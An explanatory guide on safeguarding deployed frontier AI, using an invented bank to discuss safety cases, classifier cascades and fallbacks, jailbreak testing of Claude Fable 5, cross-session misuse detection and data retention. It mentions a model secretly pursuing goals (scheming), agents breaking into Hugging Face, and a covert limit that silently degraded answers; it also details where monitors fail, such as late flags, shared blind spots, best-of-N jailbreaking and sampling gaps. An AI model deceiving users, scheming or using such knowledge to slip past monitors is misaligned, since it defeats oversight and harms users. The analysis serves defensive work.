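Goemans and colleagues want developers to improve their own tests first. A developer could estimate what someone with a given budget could get out of the model in a given time, rather than search for an absolute limit. The developer could also watch public leaderboards and retest released models when a new technique appears. Goemans and colleagues then propose four kinds of governance beyond the model.

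| Approach | What it would involve | Difficulty they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies whose products greatly increase a model's capability test and protect those products, much as developers do with models | Finding those companies among a very large number of product builders |
| Entity governance | Rules for organisations, such as internal reporting channels, safety committees and perhaps licences | It can become box-ticking, favour established companies and miss downloadable models |
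| Agent governance | Limits on what agents can reach, identifiers for each agent, and rules for how agents communicate | Tests of one model can't reveal how many agents will behave together |
| Cloud governance | Platforms verify customers or look for signs of misuse, including unusual amounts of computation | Privacy law, contracts and cost, and misuse may not stand out |

They also recommend making society more resilient, for example by having companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders, because some misuse will get past every other control.

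Goemans and colleagues concede that most products don't advance the frontier of what AI can do. Language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents use standard tools and prompts, and it may be neither feasible nor useful to make their builders test for catastrophic risks. The hypothetical bank's assistant belongs in this group. If the bank's security team used the same model in an agent that searched for unknown software flaws, as Big Sleep does, that agent would not.

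Critics could object that the base model still limits what any harness can achieve, and Goemans and colleagues accept that Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things with them, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. That is a fair answer where the danger depends on reaching a fixed level of ability. Critics could also call the alternatives premature, and several do face serious legal and technical obstacles. Goemans and colleagues answer that it would be worse to start preparing only after tests of models had failed. Google would benefit if product builders and cloud platforms took on more of the work, but Goemans and colleagues insist that the new measures should add to developers' duties, not replace them.

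### A safety case that the customer could not reuse

Even perfect tests of a model would not cover the people and software that keep it under control. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they tried to reuse a developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A component safety case makes that argument for one part and states the conditions under which someone else can build the part into a larger system.

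One trial used a fictional company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The company requires a very low risk of injury, and losses from faulty code must stay below $10 million. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals its operators don't share. Google DeepMind argued there that the model lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm in this way. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers, and began by checking whether the company could adopt that argument.

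RobotCorp could not rely on the safety case, which covered only use inside Google and took for granted Google's oversight of its own staff and systems. The case addressed "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. It also faced unresolved objections. The tests compared the model with people, but the human results were so noisy that the comparison reversed on two of five tasks. An AI might also act too fast for its overseers to respond, even if it was poor at hiding. Finally, a harness, tools and memory could produce a systems gain by giving the model a capacity for stealth that it had lacked in the tests.

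Barrett and colleagues concluded that the argument was more about what Google's controls would prevent than about what the model couldn't do. They wrote, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment".

The team then tried to build a case of its own. It narrowed the plan from general use across RobotCorp to one coding agent for product developers. It widened its definition of the system to include monitoring of the generated code, protections in the robots and a way to shut the agent down. It left Gemini out of that definition because RobotCorp could vouch for the agent as configured but not for the model. If Google replaced the model with a new version, the agent could not add code to the company's products until RobotCorp had rechecked the agent. Shutting down the agent would still not remove harmful code from robots that customers already had.

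The team still couldn't justify deploying the agent, so it asked the chief executive to decide instead whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence about them.

RobotCorp is invented, and nobody built or tested its controls, so the trial can't show that the finished argument would have been sound. It is better evidence that Google's published case, which is real, didn't transfer to this customer, for reasons that would apply to many others. However, one member of the team had led an earlier critical review of Google's case, so the trial was not a fresh assessment of it.

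A developer could help customers more by showing that its model can't cause a certain harm, even without oversight. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and point to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. A developer could instead try to show that its model is aligned well enough not to cause the harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that does this. For now, each customer has to design its own controls and prove that they work.

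### What industrial, car and railway suppliers provide

Other industries have long dealt with parts whose makers don't know where they will be used. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, the supplier of a compliant part provides a safety manual. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part not designed for any particular car, but the supplier must write down its assumptions about how a carmaker will use it. The railway standard EN 50129 includes safety application conditions that whoever installs the equipment must meet.

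Suppose a supplier's safety argument for a braking controller includes the written assumption that the car will cut power to the motor within a tenth of a second of a fault signal. A carmaker whose car takes half a second then knows that the argument doesn't apply, and can change the car or choose another part. If the assumption weren't written down, the carmaker might discover the mismatch only through an accident.

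Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply a document that states the conditions of use, describes how the model fails and how people might attack it, and gives test results for an identified configuration. Goemans and colleagues more modestly suggest that developers publish detailed model cards and explain the purpose and limits of their tests. Such documents already exist, but Ziosi and colleagues describe their adoption as uneven.

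The comparison with cars and trains is imperfect, because a braking controller has a specification and a limited range of inputs, while a language model accepts any text and customers use it for things its developer never considered. A developer could not honestly certify a model as safe for banking, but it could make narrower claims, such as how often, in a named test and harness, one version of the model followed instructions hidden in documents.

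### What the bank should ask for

The hypothetical bank should make four requests to the developer, or to the cloud platform if its contract is with the platform.

| Request | A useful answer | What the bank should do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The developer tested the model with tools that read data, but not with tools that move money | Treat the refund tool as untested |
| Known failure rates | How often this version obeys text in an uploaded document, with the test, the harness and the number of attempts | Measure the rate with its own letters |
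| Safeguards included | Which classifiers and monitoring run on this cloud platform, and which exist only in the developer's own app | Assume that none of them are present |
| Notice of changes | Advance warning when the model or its safeguards change, and when the version will be withdrawn | Repeat its most important tests on a schedule |

The bank can use the developer's failure rate to estimate how often its own controls will have to work. Suppose customers upload 200 letters a day, and the developer reports that the model treats text in a document as an instruction in 0.5% of tests. The bank should expect about one such error a day. If the refund tool's check for a real approval stops 99% of these errors, a wrong payment will get through about once every 100 days. With a limit of £500 per refund, that would cost at most about £1,800 a year, which the bank might accept.

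That is only a first estimate. The model may fail more or less often in the bank's harness than in the developer's, as experiments with the same model in different harnesses have shown. Dishonest customers will also send more forged letters once one has worked. But the bank can use the estimate to decide which number to measure first, and without a failure rate from the developer, it couldn't make any estimate until its own tests were complete.

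The bank should also ask how large a harm the developer had in mind. Evidence that a model is very unlikely to contribute to a billion-dollar disaster doesn't show that the assistant will pay a £480 refund correctly, and only the bank can test that. The bank can reasonably rely on the developer's tests for help with biological weapons, because a transaction search and a refund tool don't make the model any more able to give such help.

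Written conditions would also be useful inside the bank. If the team that told the assistant to process approved refunds promptly had recorded that this instruction depended on approvals coming only from bank staff, the team that later added document uploads could have checked whether that was still true.

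## Placing automatic checks and fallbacks around the model

The invented bank asked the developer which safeguards come with the model. Many of these are automatic checks that run while people use it, and the bank can add its own. A check can run before, during or after the model's answer, or later, across many sessions. When a check runs determines what it can catch and how long the user waits.

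### Four places for a check

| Position | Can catch | Misses | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Openly harmful requests, and hostile text in an uploaded file | Harm that appears only in the answer | One check per request, and the answer starts later |
| During the answer | Harmful text as it appears | Whatever the user has already read | Repeated checks, and an answer may stop halfway |
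| After the answer | Anything visible in the whole answer or tool call | Harm spread over several conversations | The user sees nothing until the check is complete |
| Across sessions | A task split into harmless-looking pieces, or repeated attempts to get past the other checks | The first harm, which has already happened | No delay, but somebody has to store the traffic |

The delay matters more for replies than for refund calls. If a reply takes eight seconds to generate, a customer could normally start reading after one second, but would wait more than eight if the whole reply had to be checked first. The customer would barely notice a check on a refund call, because nobody reads the call as it is generated. The bank could therefore check replies as they stream and hold each refund call until it passes a check.

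A check that reads the request and the answer together catches more harmful exchanges than a check that reads either alone. Someone might ask about chemicals under code names, so that the answer by itself looks like a soup recipe. Anthropic found that judging the whole exchange cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) by more than half, but used 50% more computation.

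Anthropic reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate check that uses more compute. Frequent false alarms from the first check are acceptable because they trigger the second check rather than a refusal. But the first check mustn't miss much, since the second never receives the exchanges it lets through.

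*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade built for production. Its first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The cascade flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and added less than a fortieth as much computation as the exchange check.

### One model, two products

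On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products use the same trained network, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in a footnote that it gave them different names because of this difference.

The products are split because the model is skilled at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model on general sale. Fable 5 passes such requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic treats the two as nearly identical in hacking ability. The same model therefore poses a different level of risk in each product.

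Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web browser.

**Classifier.** A probe screens all traffic for signs of harmful cyber use. If it flags a conversation, a separate language model examines that conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

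To **block** a response, the system stops Fable 5 before its first word or partway through the answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests, reports that flagged prompts never reached the model. That can't be quite right for cyber requests, because the probe reads activations that exist only once the model has begun to process the text.

An Opus model then answers the same request as a fallback. At launch, this was always Opus 4.8. Now Opus 5 handles biology, chemistry and AI-development requests, while Opus 4.8 still handles cyber requests. The Opus model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback.

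The app tells the user that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged message may then trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation.

A fallback is safe only if the second model can't give the dangerous help either. Anthropic therefore sets the checks separately for each model and subject. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 doesn't switch to a fallback model for biology questions because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so it does switch.

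### How well the checks held

Anthropic reported at launch that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. It also reported that an external bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a prompt, script or harness that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards weren't there.

The thousand hours are Anthropic's estimate, given in the system card, of the effort behind about 100,000 attempts in a public contest. The contest targeted Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Contestants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

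Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind and had up to 400 turns to get each model to complete a short hacking task, which it could break into smaller pieces. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to agents, where it sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet complete long attacks reliably, and their work was still under way at launch. UK AISI warned that the time this took does not measure the strength of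 the safeguards, because the testers first had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks.

A check can also fire too late to be much use. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on this test, but only after an average of 27 turns. A real attacker would keep whatever the earlier turns had produced.

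Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to hold forever. It aims to make jailbreaks require so much time and resources that it can detect them before they are widely used. Checks on single requests therefore depend on checks across sessions, which is one reason Anthropic keeps traffic from these models for 30 days.

### The safety margin

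Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A little arithmetic shows why a company might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the request through is greater:

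p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B ÷ (B + H)

If letting a harmful request through is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless. A fallback to a slightly weaker model lowers the threshold, because a weaker answer is less of a loss to the user than no answer. If the fallback makes a mistaken block a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

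Anthropic later published the categories it uses for cyber requests:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
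| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin also gives Anthropic some room for error. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The finding led to the model's brief suspension. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had elicited only abilities within the margin, not the dangerous ones it protects. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

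Anthropic later relaxed its checks on biology questions. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all of them blocked, because building a classifier that could separate medicine from weapons research would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it on new examples. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now see far fewer fallbacks, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

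Anthropic could have achieved the 85% drop in false flags by raising the classifier's threshold, which would also miss more harmful requests, so the figure alone doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. A product builder who reports a similar improvement should publish the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change, alongside the fall in false flags.

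### The same check on another surface

Fallback is on by default in Claude's apps, but customers who use the API have to configure it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without fallback, a blocked request returns a normal response with HTTP code 200, which means success. A field in the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and the content is empty if the block came before any output.

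Suppose a bank customer pastes a suspicious email into the bank's chat, including the code from its attachment, and asks whether the bank sent it. A classifier wrongly flags the message as a request about malware, and the customer gets a blank reply. The bank's engineers monitor error codes, but the refusal doesn't produce one, so their dashboard shows no problem. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for when the gap between the two counts grows.

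Cloud customers have to build more themselves. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* advises them to treat refusals as "a primary response path" because the model refuses significantly more often than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's API can retry a blocked request on another model within the same call, but the only other place this option is available is one version of Claude on Google Cloud. On Bedrock, the bank would have to use Anthropic's software kit or write the retry itself.

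The bank also needs to know how its testing software handles refusals. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that its testing tool, Inspect, ignores the fallback setting on Bedrock and shows a warning. A refusal that nothing handles typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with a fallback model and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures.

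A fallback partway through an answer can also lead an agent to repeat an action. When the API continues a streamed answer on a second model, it passes on the first model's text but not its tool calls. Suppose the bank's harness carries out each refund call as soon as it appears in the stream. Fable 5 calls the refund tool, the harness issues the refund, and then a classifier stops the rest of the answer. The second model has no record of the refund and may call the tool again. The harness can prevent this by waiting for the complete response before it runs any tool calls, and the refund tool should reject duplicates in any case.

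The bank must also test the fallback model in its own product, because that model will handle some of its conversations. Anthropic's API lets the bank name the fallback models it is willing to use. If the chosen model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so the bank still needs a sensible message for its customers.

A system prompt can make a model stricter in one product than in another, even when both use the same classifiers. In Anthropic's single-request tests, Fable 5 responded safely to 98.5% of harmful requests with the chat app's system prompt and 96.9% through the API without a system prompt. With the app's prompt, it also refused 0.49% of sensitive but acceptable requests, compared with 0.01% through the API. A product built on the API has neither the extra protection nor the extra refusals unless its own system prompt produces them.

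Updates to the checks can also reach different platforms at different times. The new biology classifier took effect in Claude's apps and on Anthropic's own platform on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. Claude Platform on AWS was also due to get it later, although Anthropic runs the model there itself. Until then, a question could trigger the fallback in a pharmacy's assistant on Bedrock while the Claude app answered it with Fable 5. An engineer comparing the two would have seen the same model name on both and might have spent days looking for a fault in the pharmacy's prompt.

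### When ChatGPT changes models for safety

ChatGPT also switches models, but to improve its responses rather than to deny users a dangerous ability. Its router sends questions that need more thought to a slower reasoning model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing model switching for safety. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such conversations with extra care.

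Users of GPT-4o reacted strongly because the model they had chosen no longer answered all their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system routes each message separately and switches from the default model only temporarily, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

That answers only part of the objection, because users have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. Claude's apps announce every fallback. OpenAI may have had a reason to be more discreet, since a banner about a safety switch could feel like a rebuke to someone who has just written about the death of someone close. But it could have shown the model's name beside each reply without mentioning safety.

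Unlike Anthropic's approach, routing each message separately doesn't move the rest of a conversation to another model after one sad remark. But a long conversation about a painful subject may alternate between models with different manners, when the user most wants consistency.

### A limit that users couldn't see

One of Fable 5's launch safeguards made the model's answers less effective without notice to users, instead of blocking their requests or passing them to Opus. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains a model across many computers, or designing AI chips.

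*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic listed possible methods: altering the prompt, using steering vectors (patterns added to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It had disclosed the practice publicly in a 319-page document, but users could not tell when it applied to them.

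Anthropic set a limit because its model might help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company later added a national-security reason, to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

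Anthropic hid the limit so that it could release it quickly. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

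AI researchers objected as soon as they found the passage. Fortune (2026) contrasted the hidden limit with the cyber and biology safeguards, which told users about the switch. Willison disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to serve its maker's goals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the limit itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it.

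Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10, the day after launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that, from that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API customers would get a reason for the refusal. The system card's changelog records the new description on June 11. The limit itself remained, although Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it.

Anthropic was right that a visible block gives an attacker information, since someone who learns that one wording failed can try another, as Anthropic's automated attacker did. But a hidden limit also keeps information from honest users who need it. A company whose training code got worse after it switched to Fable 5 might replay the recorded input, get the same poor answer, and conclude that the new model was bad at the task. It couldn't report a false positive because it wouldn't know its request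 had been flagged. Without such reports, Anthropic would have had trouble checking its claim of very few false positives.

Anthropic now also charges for some blocked requests, with the stated purpose of disrupting large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It usually doesn't charge for a request blocked before any output, but it does for blocks involving biology, AI development and attempts to extract reasoning, where it measures few false positives. Attackers probing the safeguards can still see each block but have to pay for it, and honest users occasionally pay for a request blocked by mistake.

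The invented bank may have good reasons not to tell a suspected fraudster which detail triggered the check. It can keep that detail secret and still display "We can't do this in the app. Please call us." A deliberately misleading answer would also deceive every customer the check had flagged by mistake.

### Twenty thousand false flags

The share of flags that are mistaken depends heavily on how rare the harmful cases are. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions in a few months, and in 100 of them someone tries to get into another person's account. A check catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly flags 2% of all other sessions.

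True flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95

False flags: 0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 20,000

Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 20,000) ≈ 0.5%

Only about one flag in 211 is correct, even though the check catches nearly every attack and clears 98% of honest customers. Honest sessions outnumber attacks by so much that even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the attacks do.

The bank should base its response to a flag on this share. If it locked every flagged account, it would lock out about 210 honest customers for each attacker. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each flagged session, that would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work for one person. If the app asked flagged customers to confirm their identity again before it showed account details, each honest customer would lose perhaps 20 seconds. Fable 5's fallback is similarly mild, and it needs to be because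 a fallback in even 4% of a million sessions would mean 40,000 interruptions, far too many to treat as evidence against the users.

The bank could also run the check only on riskier sessions. Suppose all 100 attacks come from the 10,000 sessions that start on an unfamiliar device. Checking just those sessions would still produce 95 true flags but only 198 false ones, so almost a third of the flags would be correct. However, the check would miss any attacker who had stolen a customer's usual phone. Anthropic similarly considers signs that an account is trustworthy when it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5, and it gives vetted organisations access with fewer restrictions.

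### Two checks with the same blind spot

The bank might add a second check with the same error rates. It could act when either check flags a session, which catches more attacks, or only when both do, which reduces false flags. Either way, the benefit depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

| Rule | Mistakes unrelated: attacks caught / false flags | Mistakes identical: attacks caught / false flags |
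|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 / 20,000 | 95 / 20,000 |
| Act if either check flags | Almost 100 / 39,600 | 95 / 20,000 |
| Act only if both flag | 90 / 400 | 95 / 20,000 |

If the mistakes are identical, the second check adds cost and delay but changes no result. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Under the "either" rule, the share of attacks that gets through is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those also missed by the second

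The first check misses 5 of the 100 attacks. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, the second would miss 5% of those five, or 0.25 attacks on average. If it instead missed 60% of the five, three attacks would get through. The bank can't predict which will happen just from knowing that the second check catches 95% of all attacks.

Two classifiers are likely to share blind spots if they were trained on the same examples or check the same text. An attack could get past both if it is in a language that was rare in their training data or is spread over several sessions. Attackers make the overlap worse by rewording a request until it gets through and then reusing the wording that worked.

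A second check helps most when it examines different information from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that probes, which read the model's internal activations, and separate classifiers, which read the text, pick up complementary signals, so combining them can be more robust than using either alone. The bank could pair a classifier that reads messages with ordinary code that checks the device, login time and recent address changes. That code might catch an attacker who writes exactly like an honest customer but uses an unfamiliar phone.

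The bank can measure the overlap by running the second check on attacks that the first one missed. With only 100 test attacks, it would have about five such cases, too few to be informative. With 1,000 it would have about 50, enough to tell whether the second check catches most of them or almost none.

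## Deciding who may read the traffic

Checking across sessions can find misuse that a classifier misses when it judges one request at a time, but only if someone has kept the earlier traffic. In 2026, AI developers and their business customers argued over who should keep that traffic and who should be allowed to read it.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, whatever happened to the others. After 400 tries, the chance that at least one has worked is:

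1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

When someone sends 400 nearly identical prompts in a day, a classifier with no record of earlier requests rates each one as a small risk. Detecting the repetition, which is suspicious even if every prompt failed, requires software that can look back over the day's requests.

An attacker can also split a job into parts. *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* (The Next Web) explains that several conversations may each look like ordinary research and suggest an attempted cyberattack only when read together. If the parts come from different accounts, even a complete record of one account may look innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations, and its AI agent delegated tasks to other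 agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Why a bank would rather its supplier stored nothing

Many businesses have an arrangement called zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's staff can't review this content, and the company doesn't train models on business customers' data unless they opt in. Without the arrangement, OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

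A bank's prompts contain account details, a hospital's contain health records, and a law firm's contain advice that the law protects from disclosure. Rules often limit who may see such material, and they rarely allow access to a reviewer at an AI company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Each extra copy of the data also increases the risk of a leak.

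Zero data retention has exceptions. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI's promise about access covers its personnel, but its automated safety systems still process the content. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. Even for customers with zero retention, some features store data, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, which normally stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. If a tool sends data to an outside service, that service's rules apply.

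Zero data retention determines only whether the supplier also has a copy of the bank's logs. The hypothetical bank would still keep its own, since its engineers need the exact input to trace a fault and its staff need the conversations to handle complaints.

### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers these models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. If an automated system flags a prompt or output, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

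Under the June rule, Amazon Bedrock customers' data left Amazon's security boundary, and Bedrock's old data-sharing setting presumably existed to allow this. Under the current policy, data from Bedrock stays with Amazon and data from Google's platform stays with Google.

According to Anthropic, customers generally understood the reason for the rule, but many in regulated industries found it hard to use models on these terms. The rule did not affect their existing models, so they could keep zero retention by staying with a less capable Claude model.

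On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while OpenAI itself keeps no content. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, but said that some recent releases had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive material. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) made the contrast with Anthropic explicit. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required records in their own cloud accounts, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026).

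Anthropic announced that plan on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI's preview can't have prompted the whole design, though it may have hurried the announcement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing the largest US banks had spent months working on the plan with Anthropic. The group's president said they had to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

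Anthropic restored zero retention on Fable models for eligible customers until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer to customers' "own internal business applications". A tool for the invented bank's programmers would fit that limit, but an assistant for the public may not. Providers of some products built on Claude can extend the offer to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic, but this doesn't obviously help a bank whose customers are individuals.

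Both systems had reached customers by December. OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22, according to Convective. OpenAI's documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as an option and cites the promised technical white paper. Customers still need OpenAI's approval for zero retention and must set up their own storage. Anthropic's system reached its first customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), and is now in public beta for eligible organisations. It works on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.

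Individual subscribers get neither. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

### How OpenAI's system works

Suppose a thief has stolen the logins of four programmers at the invented bank, all of whom use a coding assistant. The thief uses the first account to ask how the payments software checks a user's identity, the second to ask for flaws in one of its files, the third to request a script that copies a database in small pieces, and the fourth to ask which network traffic the bank's monitoring ignores. Each request could be part of a programmer's normal work.

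If the assistant uses an OpenAI model, a classifier checks each request as before. When the classifier refers an exchange for closer examination, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. Convective, which bases its description of these steps on OpenAI's technical guide, says the record expires after 30 days and the bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is stored, but no copy of the record. If the bank manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record.

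Automated systems then examine related records together. If they connect the thief's requests, the bank gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category of the activity and its severity. OpenAI can decide from that whether to restrict the account. The bank investigates with its own records, and may show some of them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal or needs help.

Storing only some exchanges keeps down the amount of sensitive material in the records, but it can leave gaps. Suppose the thief makes 20 requests, all too ordinary for the classifier to refer, and the sampling rule picks one request in ten. (That rate is invented.) The system needs at least two of them to connect anything, and the chance of having two or more is:

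1 − 0.9²⁰ − (20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹) ≈ 61%

In the other 39% of cases there would be nothing to compare. A classifier that referred even mildly odd requests would reduce that share, but would also mean storing more material.

The encryption keeps OpenAI's staff from reading the records, but the software that analyses them has to read the text. The bank therefore relies on that software to send out only the alert. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, describes techniques that could support a promise to do this in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing isolates data from the machine's operator during processing, and remote attestation provides cryptographic evidence of which software is running. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties. One reason is that a customer that has checked one version of the software knows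 nothing about the next.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research made a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thought the design was entirely feasible, because security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation, but he thought customers would find it hard to verify. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

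### How Anthropic's system works

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank can choose three protections separately: storage in its own cloud account, encryption with its own keys, and review by software only. It should confirm that all three are on, because storing the records in its own account doesn't by itself determine who may review them.

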